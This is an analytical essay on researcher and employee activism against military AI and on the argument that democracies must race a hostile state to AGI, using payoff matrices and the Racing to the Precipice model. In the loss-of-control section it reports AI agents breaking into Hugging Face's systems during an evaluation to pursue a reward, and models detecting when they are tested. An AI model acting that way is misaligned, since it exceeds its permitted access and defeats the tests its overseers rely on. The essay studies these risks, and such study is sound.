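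*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to early 2013, a few months after the directive, so the campaign can't have prompted the directive. ICRAC joined Human Rights Watch and other organizations in the campaign, which sought a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Late that year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already banned blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Belfield thinks AI researchers played key roles in getting the issue onto the UN agenda. But the talks ran by consensus, so a few states could block any decision.

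### The open letter of 2015

On July 28, 2015, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. Its definition included armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones whose human pilots choose every target. The signers expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades," and they were about right, since both sides of the war in Ukraine have since used drones that can attack on their own.

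According to the text published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the signers granted that robots could spare the lives of a country's own soldiers, but thought this would also make it easier to start wars. Their main argument was that, while nuclear weapons need rare materials, autonomous weapons would be cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and would eventually reach terrorists and dictators. They warned that if any major power pushed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable," and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

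Richardson's equations support the worry about cost, because a cheap weapon puts a low burden, a, on the country that buys it, so little restrains the buildup driven by fear of the rival. But cheapness also makes a ban harder to enforce. For nuclear weapons, inspectors can look for uranium plants, whereas a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to become autonomous. The letter did not explain how anyone would verify a ban. It also cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as successes, although the Soviet Union had built Biopreparat while it was a party to the biological weapons treaty.

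In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signers. Belfield put the number of researchers at 4,500 by 2020. The researchers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed. More than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies sent the UN a similar letter in August 2017.

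### A pledge and a boycott

These letters asked governments to act. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked researchers and companies to make a commitment of their own. Signatories of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reported signatures from 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organizations, including Google DeepMind. The pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only shoot down other weapons.

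Many signers gave up little, as with the Star Wars pledge of the 1980s. University College London, for example, was not going to sell autonomous weapons anyway. Clearpath Robotics, which also signed, gave up more because it makes robots. Nobody was responsible for checking whether signers kept their word. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that two of Musk's companies had entered a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Musk had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. The contest's later phases include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder. Whether taking part breaks the pledge depends on whether a person will approve each attack.

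In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading research university, opened a center for AI and national defense with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the center would join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, began asking KAIST about its plans in early March. On April 4, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

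The president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention to build "killer robots" and gave almost exactly that promise. Walsh at first said the reply left "some questions unanswered," according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. He had heard that the center was working on four autonomous weapons, including a submarine. The signers nevertheless ended the boycott on April 9 (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

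The boycott worked fast because KAIST depended on international collaboration and could meet the demand by making a statement. It is less clear that the boycott changed the laboratory's work. The signers had not asked KAIST to close the center or let outsiders inspect it, and KAIST said it had never planned to develop the autonomous weapons they feared. Its promise would still have allowed work on a submarine that fires only with an operator's approval, and did not prevent Hanwha from developing autonomous weapons itself.

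### Project Maven and the letter to Pichai

At the same time, Google's staff were protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, although the software it was building was not a weapon. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, started the project in 2017 after raising concerns about China's progress in military AI, according to the *Project Maven* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google's part was to build software that picked out vehicles and other objects in wide-area footage, tracked their movements and passed the results to the Pentagon.

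The public learned of Google's role in March 2018, and the company defended it as "non-offensive." Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google had delivered it (reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*). They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology," and warned that the contract would hurt its ability to recruit.

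Some managers had evidently pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. The letter answered that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to others. That is a good argument that Google was responsible, but it leaves open the possibility that the Pentagon would get its software anyway.

In April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). The total later passed 4,000, and at least a dozen people resigned. ICRAC organized a letter of support from academics in May. At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

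On June 7 Pichai published a set of AI principles. AFP's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that Google would not use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people," but would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. This was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the employees had asked for. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to the principles. Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

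The protest very probably changed Google's decision. The company had defended the contract in March and gave it up within three months, and no technical failure or budget cut would otherwise explain the change. Similar pressure failed at Microsoft, where employees asked the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft kept bidding and won the contract in October 2019.

### Who did the work instead

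Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that had worked with the military for years, stepped in shortly afterward and has remained the main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2019, Microsoft began related work on identifying objects in aerial footage for about $30 million, and Amazon followed in 2020 for about $20 million, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google's contract was due to run out in 2019, so its departure is unlikely to have left a long gap.

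Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, doubts that Palantir simply took over Google's job. He points out in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that Maven also used satellite images and social media, and that public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do. The Google employees had named both companies as participants in 2018. Google was therefore one of several suppliers, which made it easier to replace than if it had been building the whole system.

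Some engineers may have kept their own work out of drone warfare, which matters to them. But the protest had little influence on military decisions, since the Pentagon neither canceled Maven nor visibly slowed it.

### The Pentagon's case for working with it

The protest worried the Pentagon, which no longer paid for most AI research and needed the companies that did. In February 2020, on the advice of a board led by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, it adopted five ethical principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable meant, among other things, that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, see the principles partly as an effort to improve relations with the technology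 industry. If so, the protest may have had some influence on them, but the Pentagon had been seeking closer ties with Silicon Valley since at least 2015 and had its own reasons to want reliable software.

Company leaders argued for cooperation with the military. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that taking part would let the company join the debate over responsible use. His argument is similar to the common claim that if a company refuses the work, someone less careful will do it. On the other side, Bengio objected that military organizations "put duty before morality."

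Other companies did do the Maven work, which supports half of the claim about less careful hands, but this doesn't show that they did it less carefully. No public comparison of Google's software with its successors' could settle the matter. A careful supplier also needs some say over how the customer uses its product. In 2018 Greene could tell employees what the software was for, but neither she nor Google's engineers commanded the drones.

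### What AI professionals told pollsters

The protest gave the impression that most AI professionals refused to work for the military. Aiken and colleagues tested this for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the spring of 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at companies in six US metropolitan areas. Of the respondents, 38 percent felt positive about working on a Pentagon AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

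People's willingness to work on a Pentagon contract depended heavily on the kind of project. In an experiment, the researchers assigned each person one of five imaginary contracts. Of those assigned to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86 percent (about 18 of 21 people) were willing to do the work, compared with 42 percent (about 8 of 19) of those assigned to build augmented reality headsets for US soldiers in combat. These groups were small, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work remained when the researchers combined the groups, so it is more trustworthy than either percentage.

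Only 160 people, or 4 percent of those invited, replied to the survey. People who disliked the Pentagon may have been more or less likely than others to reply. Removing the references to national defense from the invitation did not noticeably change the response rate, which is slight evidence against such a bias.

The hostile-state argument seems to have encouraged people who already agreed with it and persuaded few others. In the survey, 40 percent of those already positive about Pentagon work said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who were negative. Among the negative group, 45 percent said they would be more willing if the work had no combat uses.

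In 2022, RAND published a second survey of American software engineers and other technical staff. It presented imagined uses of AI that differed in how destructive they were, how far they were from the battlefield and how closely people supervised them. Most respondents did not oppose the Pentagon's basic mission or many military uses of AI, according to the abstract reprinted by the bookseller Menrva Books (2022). CSET compared the two surveys and found that most respondents in both were comfortable doing Pentagon work.

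CSET also argued that some of the resistance rested on misconceptions, such as the belief that Pentagon AI work meant building autonomous killer drones. Most of the work in 2020 did not involve building them, but the worry looks less like a misconception now that the Pentagon is running a contest for drone swarms. Both surveys also predate the current generation of AI models and the military contracts for them, so they are better evidence of opinion in the years of the Google protest than of opinion today.

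### Belfield's conditions

Two years after the protest, Belfield attributed the researchers' successes to their standing as experts, a shared culture, and skills that employers found hard to replace. He expected their standing as experts to last but was unsure whether the other two would.

The researchers' expertise got them a hearing while the subject was new. Belfield treated them as an epistemic community, like the arms control experts behind the ABM Treaty, and noted that such groups have the most influence early, before governments have fixed the terms of a debate. He also noted that campaigners lacked data on the harm autonomous weapons would do, because hardly anyone had used them. Some data has since begun to come from wars, but by then armies already have the weapons and reasons to keep them. The Pentagon can now also seek advice from AI experts who support its work, as it could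 in 1945 when the physicists disagreed.

The shared culture was probably weaker than it looked. Belfield was describing people who attended the same few conferences and used the same free journals, and he feared that newcomers would not absorb their values. In the same year, the CSET survey covered a wider group and found no common view of military work. Few respondents would consider resigning or protesting in public if their employer bid for a contract they disliked. By contrast, in a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought harmful. Even so, a few thousand determined employees won at Google in 2018, so a campaign can succeed without broad agreement if the company is vulnerable.

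Belfield explained that Google was vulnerable because it depended on consumers' goodwill and on engineers it could not easily replace, while Palantir sold mainly to large clients. This explains well why Google left Maven and Palantir stayed. In an appendix, however, Belfield treated employees as a group that could veto American work on autonomous weapons. That part of his account has held up badly, because Google's staff could stop only their own company and the Pentagon just needed another capable company to agree.

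Since then, having scarce skills has not been enough for protesting employees to succeed. In April 2026 about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind. Google could not dismiss them as easy to replace, but it went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The 2018 letter had drawn several times as many signatures, though it had circulated for longer.

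The threat to quit had also weakened, because an engineer who left Google over the contract would have found most of the obvious alternative employers doing the same kind of work. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted similar terms, and Anthropic as the only company to refuse.

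## 2013–2026: the argument that a hostile state will build military AGI first

Although Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Pentagon different answers, the heads of both companies have said that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states such as China. Their reasoning is the hostile-state argument of 1939, applied to software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind it, although they reject the conclusion. The whole argument runs as follows:

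1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A hostile state's victory would be a disaster.
4. That state is racing to build AGI, or will race.
5. So we must get there first.

People can accept this argument without being certain of every premise. Even a ten percent chance that a hostile government would permanently dominate everyone else might justify expensive precautions, by the rule Szilard followed in early 1939. But, as *Are you really in a race?* points out, his case also shows why people should check that there is a race at all. Premise 4 depends on what China is actually building.

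### From Bostrom to the AI Action Plan

The argument's central concept comes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination." This requires much more than having the world's strongest armed forces, which the United States has had for decades without being able to give orders to China or Russia.

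In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the concept into a policy proposal in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible." According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would speed up all of science and technology, including weapons research. He considered China a serious competitor and feared that a Chinese victory might lead to a stable global totalitarian regime. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Once the United States was clearly winning, he wanted it to offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on who could have the technology.

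Some US policymakers reportedly read the essay. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission may have borrowed the idea from Aschenbrenner, but it was already common in Washington.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but the government had not agreed on what the winner would get. Several of the president's advisers rejected the premise that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." This focus on market share helps explain why the administration resumed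 sales of some Nvidia chips to China. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how the decision angered national security experts. Selling the chips could make sense if the aim is for everyone to use American products, but it would be reckless if they might help China to world domination.

### Who spread the race story

Technology companies had been warning about a race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these warnings to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

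Other companies used the argument to win contracts or avoid regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the mixing of economic and security goals a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

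Transformer's article summarizes a study that the article's author helped write. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which according to the article shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Both facts are reasons for caution, but the testimony and the contracts are on record.

Many officials who had no company to promote also believed in the race. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. WIRED traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The controls cost American chipmakers sales. Nvidia called them "misguided," and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger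 controls. A government that was only repeating industry's views probably wouldn't have chosen this policy. The argument also has supporters in the military. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls on officers to help the "Free World" win the AGI race.

The officials were not completely independent of the industry. Matheny had also worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt and included many industry insiders. Its 2021 report had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Still, the officials' belief in the argument explains the chip controls better than lobbying does, though self-interest explains much of the campaign against safety rules. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to believe the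 argument, but the chip controls he supports also hold back his Chinese competitors.

### Is AGI close?

The first premise looks stronger in late 2026 than when Aschenbrenner wrote. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about three and a half hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, an estimate the company made using its own models.

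*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since moved earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

The security scholar Jon Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) argues that AI companies and defense contractors profit from exaggeration, and that computers "don't give a damn" and so can't exercise judgment. The incentive to exaggerate is real, as the 2017 sales pitch suggests. But a program can find a flaw in a power station's software without caring about the power station. The objection about judgment is therefore stronger against handing command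 decisions to AI than against the claim that AI will soon do most intellectual work.

The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can say exactly what AGI is or whether people could control it. The lack of a definition matters less for military purposes than it may seem, because a system that is superhuman at hacking and weapons design but poor at law could still upset the balance of power. A government would be imprudent to plan as if such systems were decades away, but it would also be wrong to treat 2027 as an established deadline.

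### What a decisive advantage would take

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect the military uses that Aschenbrenner and researchers at RAND have suggested for AGI:

- new weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones
- defenses that could stop a nuclear attack
- cyber attacks that could stop a rival from retaliating
- very large swarms of drones that act together
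- automated factories that turn out weapons in enormous numbers
- "fog-of-war machines" that make information about the battlefield untrustworthy

Most of these would be dangerous but not decisive. The Soviet Union had a large stock of biological weapons but never gained anything like domination from it. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to escape nuclear retaliation, so the claims about missile defense and cyber attack matter most for the second premise.

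Its supporters expect AI to produce such weapons quickly by automating AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that research normally advances one unit a year and that automation makes it ten times as fast. If country A automates its research six months before country B, then by the time B automates, A is ahead by five units, or five years of ordinary progress, instead of half a unit. If each new system speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing. This is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive.

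The gap stays that large only if progress doesn't slow down and B can't copy A's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that each further gain from more data and computing power may be harder to achieve, which would help the follower. They also suspect that AGI will not arrive as a single step that beats everything before it. If AI advances in many small steps, a one-step lead would give a country little, and it might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate its rival.

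Copying could erase even a large lead. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. Security is commonly rated on a scale of five levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level two or three. A competitor can also train its own system on a model's answers, a method called distillation. Aschenbrenner agreed that theft was a serious problem and called for much better security. But a thief still needs enough chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it.

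*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads have been short so far, but it can't show that they will stay short, because the argument for a decisive advantage is about what happens after AI does most AI research. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That prediction can only now be tested.

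### Fearon on nuclear retaliation

In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. North Korea's economy is far smaller than South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win, even if it is poorer and has the weaker army.

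A country with AGI could change this only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or by intercepting nearly all of them in flight. If a strike on 100 targets, including submarines and mobile launchers, had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. A leader who ordered it would probably face retaliation. Nobody could rehearse the attack either, and Parnas made the same objection to missile defense software in 1985.

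A threatened state could also make the attack harder, even without AGI. Fearon suggests thoroughly disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, building decoys, and making some military choices by coin toss so that no computer can predict them. If missile defense became very good, a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense.

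Cyber attack is the most serious threat to this argument, since a single flaw could disable many weapons at once, and their failures would no longer be independent. Fearon thinks the damage would probably be temporary and the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or the overthrow of the government. But a few hours without communications might be enough for an attacker who had prepared. Fearon also admits he has no good answer if AGI learns to brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. New weapons such as Poseidon also take years to build, so a state would have to begin before its rival's breakthrough.

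Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They quote a comparison of people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't help a government choose a policy. As Fearon says, if AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defense is worth building, and nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

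Armed forces would also need time to use what AGI invents. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, they would need factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Automated factories might shorten this delay, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

AGI would probably give its first owner important military and economic advantages. But that owner would need a long lead, well-guarded models and a way around every countermeasure to dominate a nuclear-armed rival completely, so the second premise is the weakest of the first three. Fearon's argument is more reassuring for China, Russia and the United States than for countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Poland, which would depend on allies willing to risk nuclear war for them.

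Leaders might also act on the second premise when it is false. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might strike first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a preventive attack on AI itself would be hard, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

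### What if the right side wins?

The third premise seems obvious to most people who live in democracies. If an authoritarian government gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could abolish free elections elsewhere and use AI to watch everyone. There might be no foreign power left to oppose it and no realistic chance of a revolt, so the disaster could be permanent.

The argument also assumes that victory by one's own state would turn out much better than victory by a hostile one. A lead large enough to dominate foreigners might also let a president or a company head dominate their fellow citizens. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on "AI-enabled coups," in which a leader builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse to obey. A loyal AI workforce would remove that obstacle. *Counter-considerations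 on AI Arms Races* asks whether people who want the United States to race are assuming that its values are better than everyone else's.

A decisive advantage could weaken the courts, elections and free press that plausibly make misuse less likely in the United States than in China. Anyone who relies on these institutions has to explain how they would restrain whoever controls the system, and that explanation is missing from most versions of the hostile-state argument.

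Loss of control would change the premise more. AI is aligned if it acts as its designers or users intend, and nobody knows how to guarantee this for a system much more capable than people. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as a case of AI knowingly violating its rules in pursuit of a reward. They also cite OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model to show that the newest systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Developers can't reliably keep these systems within bounds. The systems are not taking over the world, but more capable ones would be harder to stop.

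If a superintelligent system escaped control, it would make little difference whether Americans or Chinese had built it. Suppose the chance of this is 30 percent whichever country gets there first. Winning the race would then not reduce the risk. The best reply from supporters of the argument is that a hostile state would be more careless, so the risk would be 30 percent if it won and perhaps 10 percent if their own state did. This reply requires evidence about both countries' safety practices, and it assumes that hurrying would not make their own state careless too.

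### Building a military AGI or taking one over

A government could build a military AGI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. It would hire the researchers, gather the chips in guarded data centers and train the system for war from the beginning. Or it could let companies build AGI for ordinary customers and take it over once it worked, by contract, law or seizure. Aschenbrenner proposed that the US government take over the leading laboratories. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he had expected.

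A takeover might leave almost no trace until it happened, whereas a state program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would require a budget, secret hiring and large purchases of chips that others could detect. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks that outside signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in the same collection that civilian and military AI often do the same thing. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can find similar flaws in a power grid for an army to attack.

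The delay between takeover and military use would depend on the job. Hacking or war planning might need only new instructions and access to secret data. Missile defense and drone swarms would also need factories and launch sites, which satellites can photograph. So if intelligence agencies found no military AGI program in China, they could be fairly confident that China was not about to deploy a missile shield designed by AGI, but much less confident that it was not about to launch a cyber attack using AGI. General Groves was in a similar position when he found no sign of a German bomb but could not conclude from this that there wasn't one. Chinese agencies looking at American companies would have the same difficulty.

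### Each state is the other's hostile state

A Chinese official could make the same five-step argument, changing only the name of the hostile state, and could quote Americans in support of premise 3. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would allow its owner to "obliterate the military power of a rival without taking significant casualties." In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a strategy in which allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior army. The Chinese Communist Party would see this as a plan to remove it from power, though many Americans would consider the offer generous.

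Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a state's own interest from the claim that its victory would be better for the world. Only the first claim applies equally to every state in the race. Someone can consistently believe that American dominance would be better for humanity than Chinese dominance, but that belief is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government. European governments have their own reasons for concern. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers that want to avoid coming under either country's influence.

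No country is known to have a military AGI, so Richardson's y is apparently zero. The United States and China are reacting to forecasts of what the other might build, and each can raise the other's forecast by announcing its plans. Rhodium Group warns that as the United States tries harder to slow Chinese AI, a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

Abiri finds that companies and officials in both countries cite the race as a reason to avoid regulation. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance," made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

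## 2013–2026: whether racing is the best answer to a rival

The hostile-state argument concludes that a country must build AGI before its rival does. But racing isn't necessarily the best reply to a rival that may be racing, because a race also affects what the rival does and how careful both sides are. Researchers have studied whether racing is the best reply using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and by looking at real and simulated arms races.

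### When racing is the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, A and B. A higher number means a better outcome for the country that receives it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore gets more by racing whatever B does, which makes racing A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

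Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think three of these payoffs are wrong. They give each side 1 instead of 2 when both race, because a race makes a catastrophe more likely for both. For example, if racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing down would delay safety research too. That may be true of technical research, but laws and agreements between governments take years however good the models are.

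This change alone does not affect the decision, because A still prefers 4 to 3 and 1 to 0. Racing can be each country's best reply even when the race is terrible for both.

The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer dominant, but A still loses nothing by racing, since it does equally well either way if B holds back and better by racing if B races. Only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation, does A do better by holding back if B does too.

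| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each country does best by doing what the other does. If q is the probability that B races, A can expect 5(1 − q) from holding back and 3(1 − q) + q from racing. The two are equal when q is 2/3, so A should race only if it thinks B is more than 67 percent likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact figure is just an illustration. For any payoffs that make an assurance game, the tipping point is

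q* = (N − U) / ((N − U) + (R − L))

Here N is A's payoff when neither races, U when only A races, R when both race, and L when only B races. As R falls toward L, the tipping point rises toward 1. If racing each other is as bad for A as letting B race alone, A never gains by racing, however likely B is to race.

A shared race could also be worse than losing, for instance if it led to human extinction. Suppose R is −1 in the original matrix and the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers to race only if B is less than 50 percent likely to race. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to convince the other that it will race no matter what, and both may succeed.

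The matrices show that supporters and critics of racing disagree about whether winning alone would be better than mutual restraint, and whether losing would be worse than a race that both sides run. They do not refute the case for racing, because someone who expects the first AGI to bring lasting domination can set U at 6, which restores the prisoner's dilemma.

They also treat q as fixed, when A's own behavior may change it. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that B will race with 80 percent probability if A races, but only 40 percent if A holds back. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is then 1.4 from racing and 3 from holding back. If A wrongly assumes that B is 80 percent likely to race in either case, it expects only 1 from holding back, so it races. An analyst can therefore estimate B's intentions correctly and still give bad advice by ignoring how B will respond to A.

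### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

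A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

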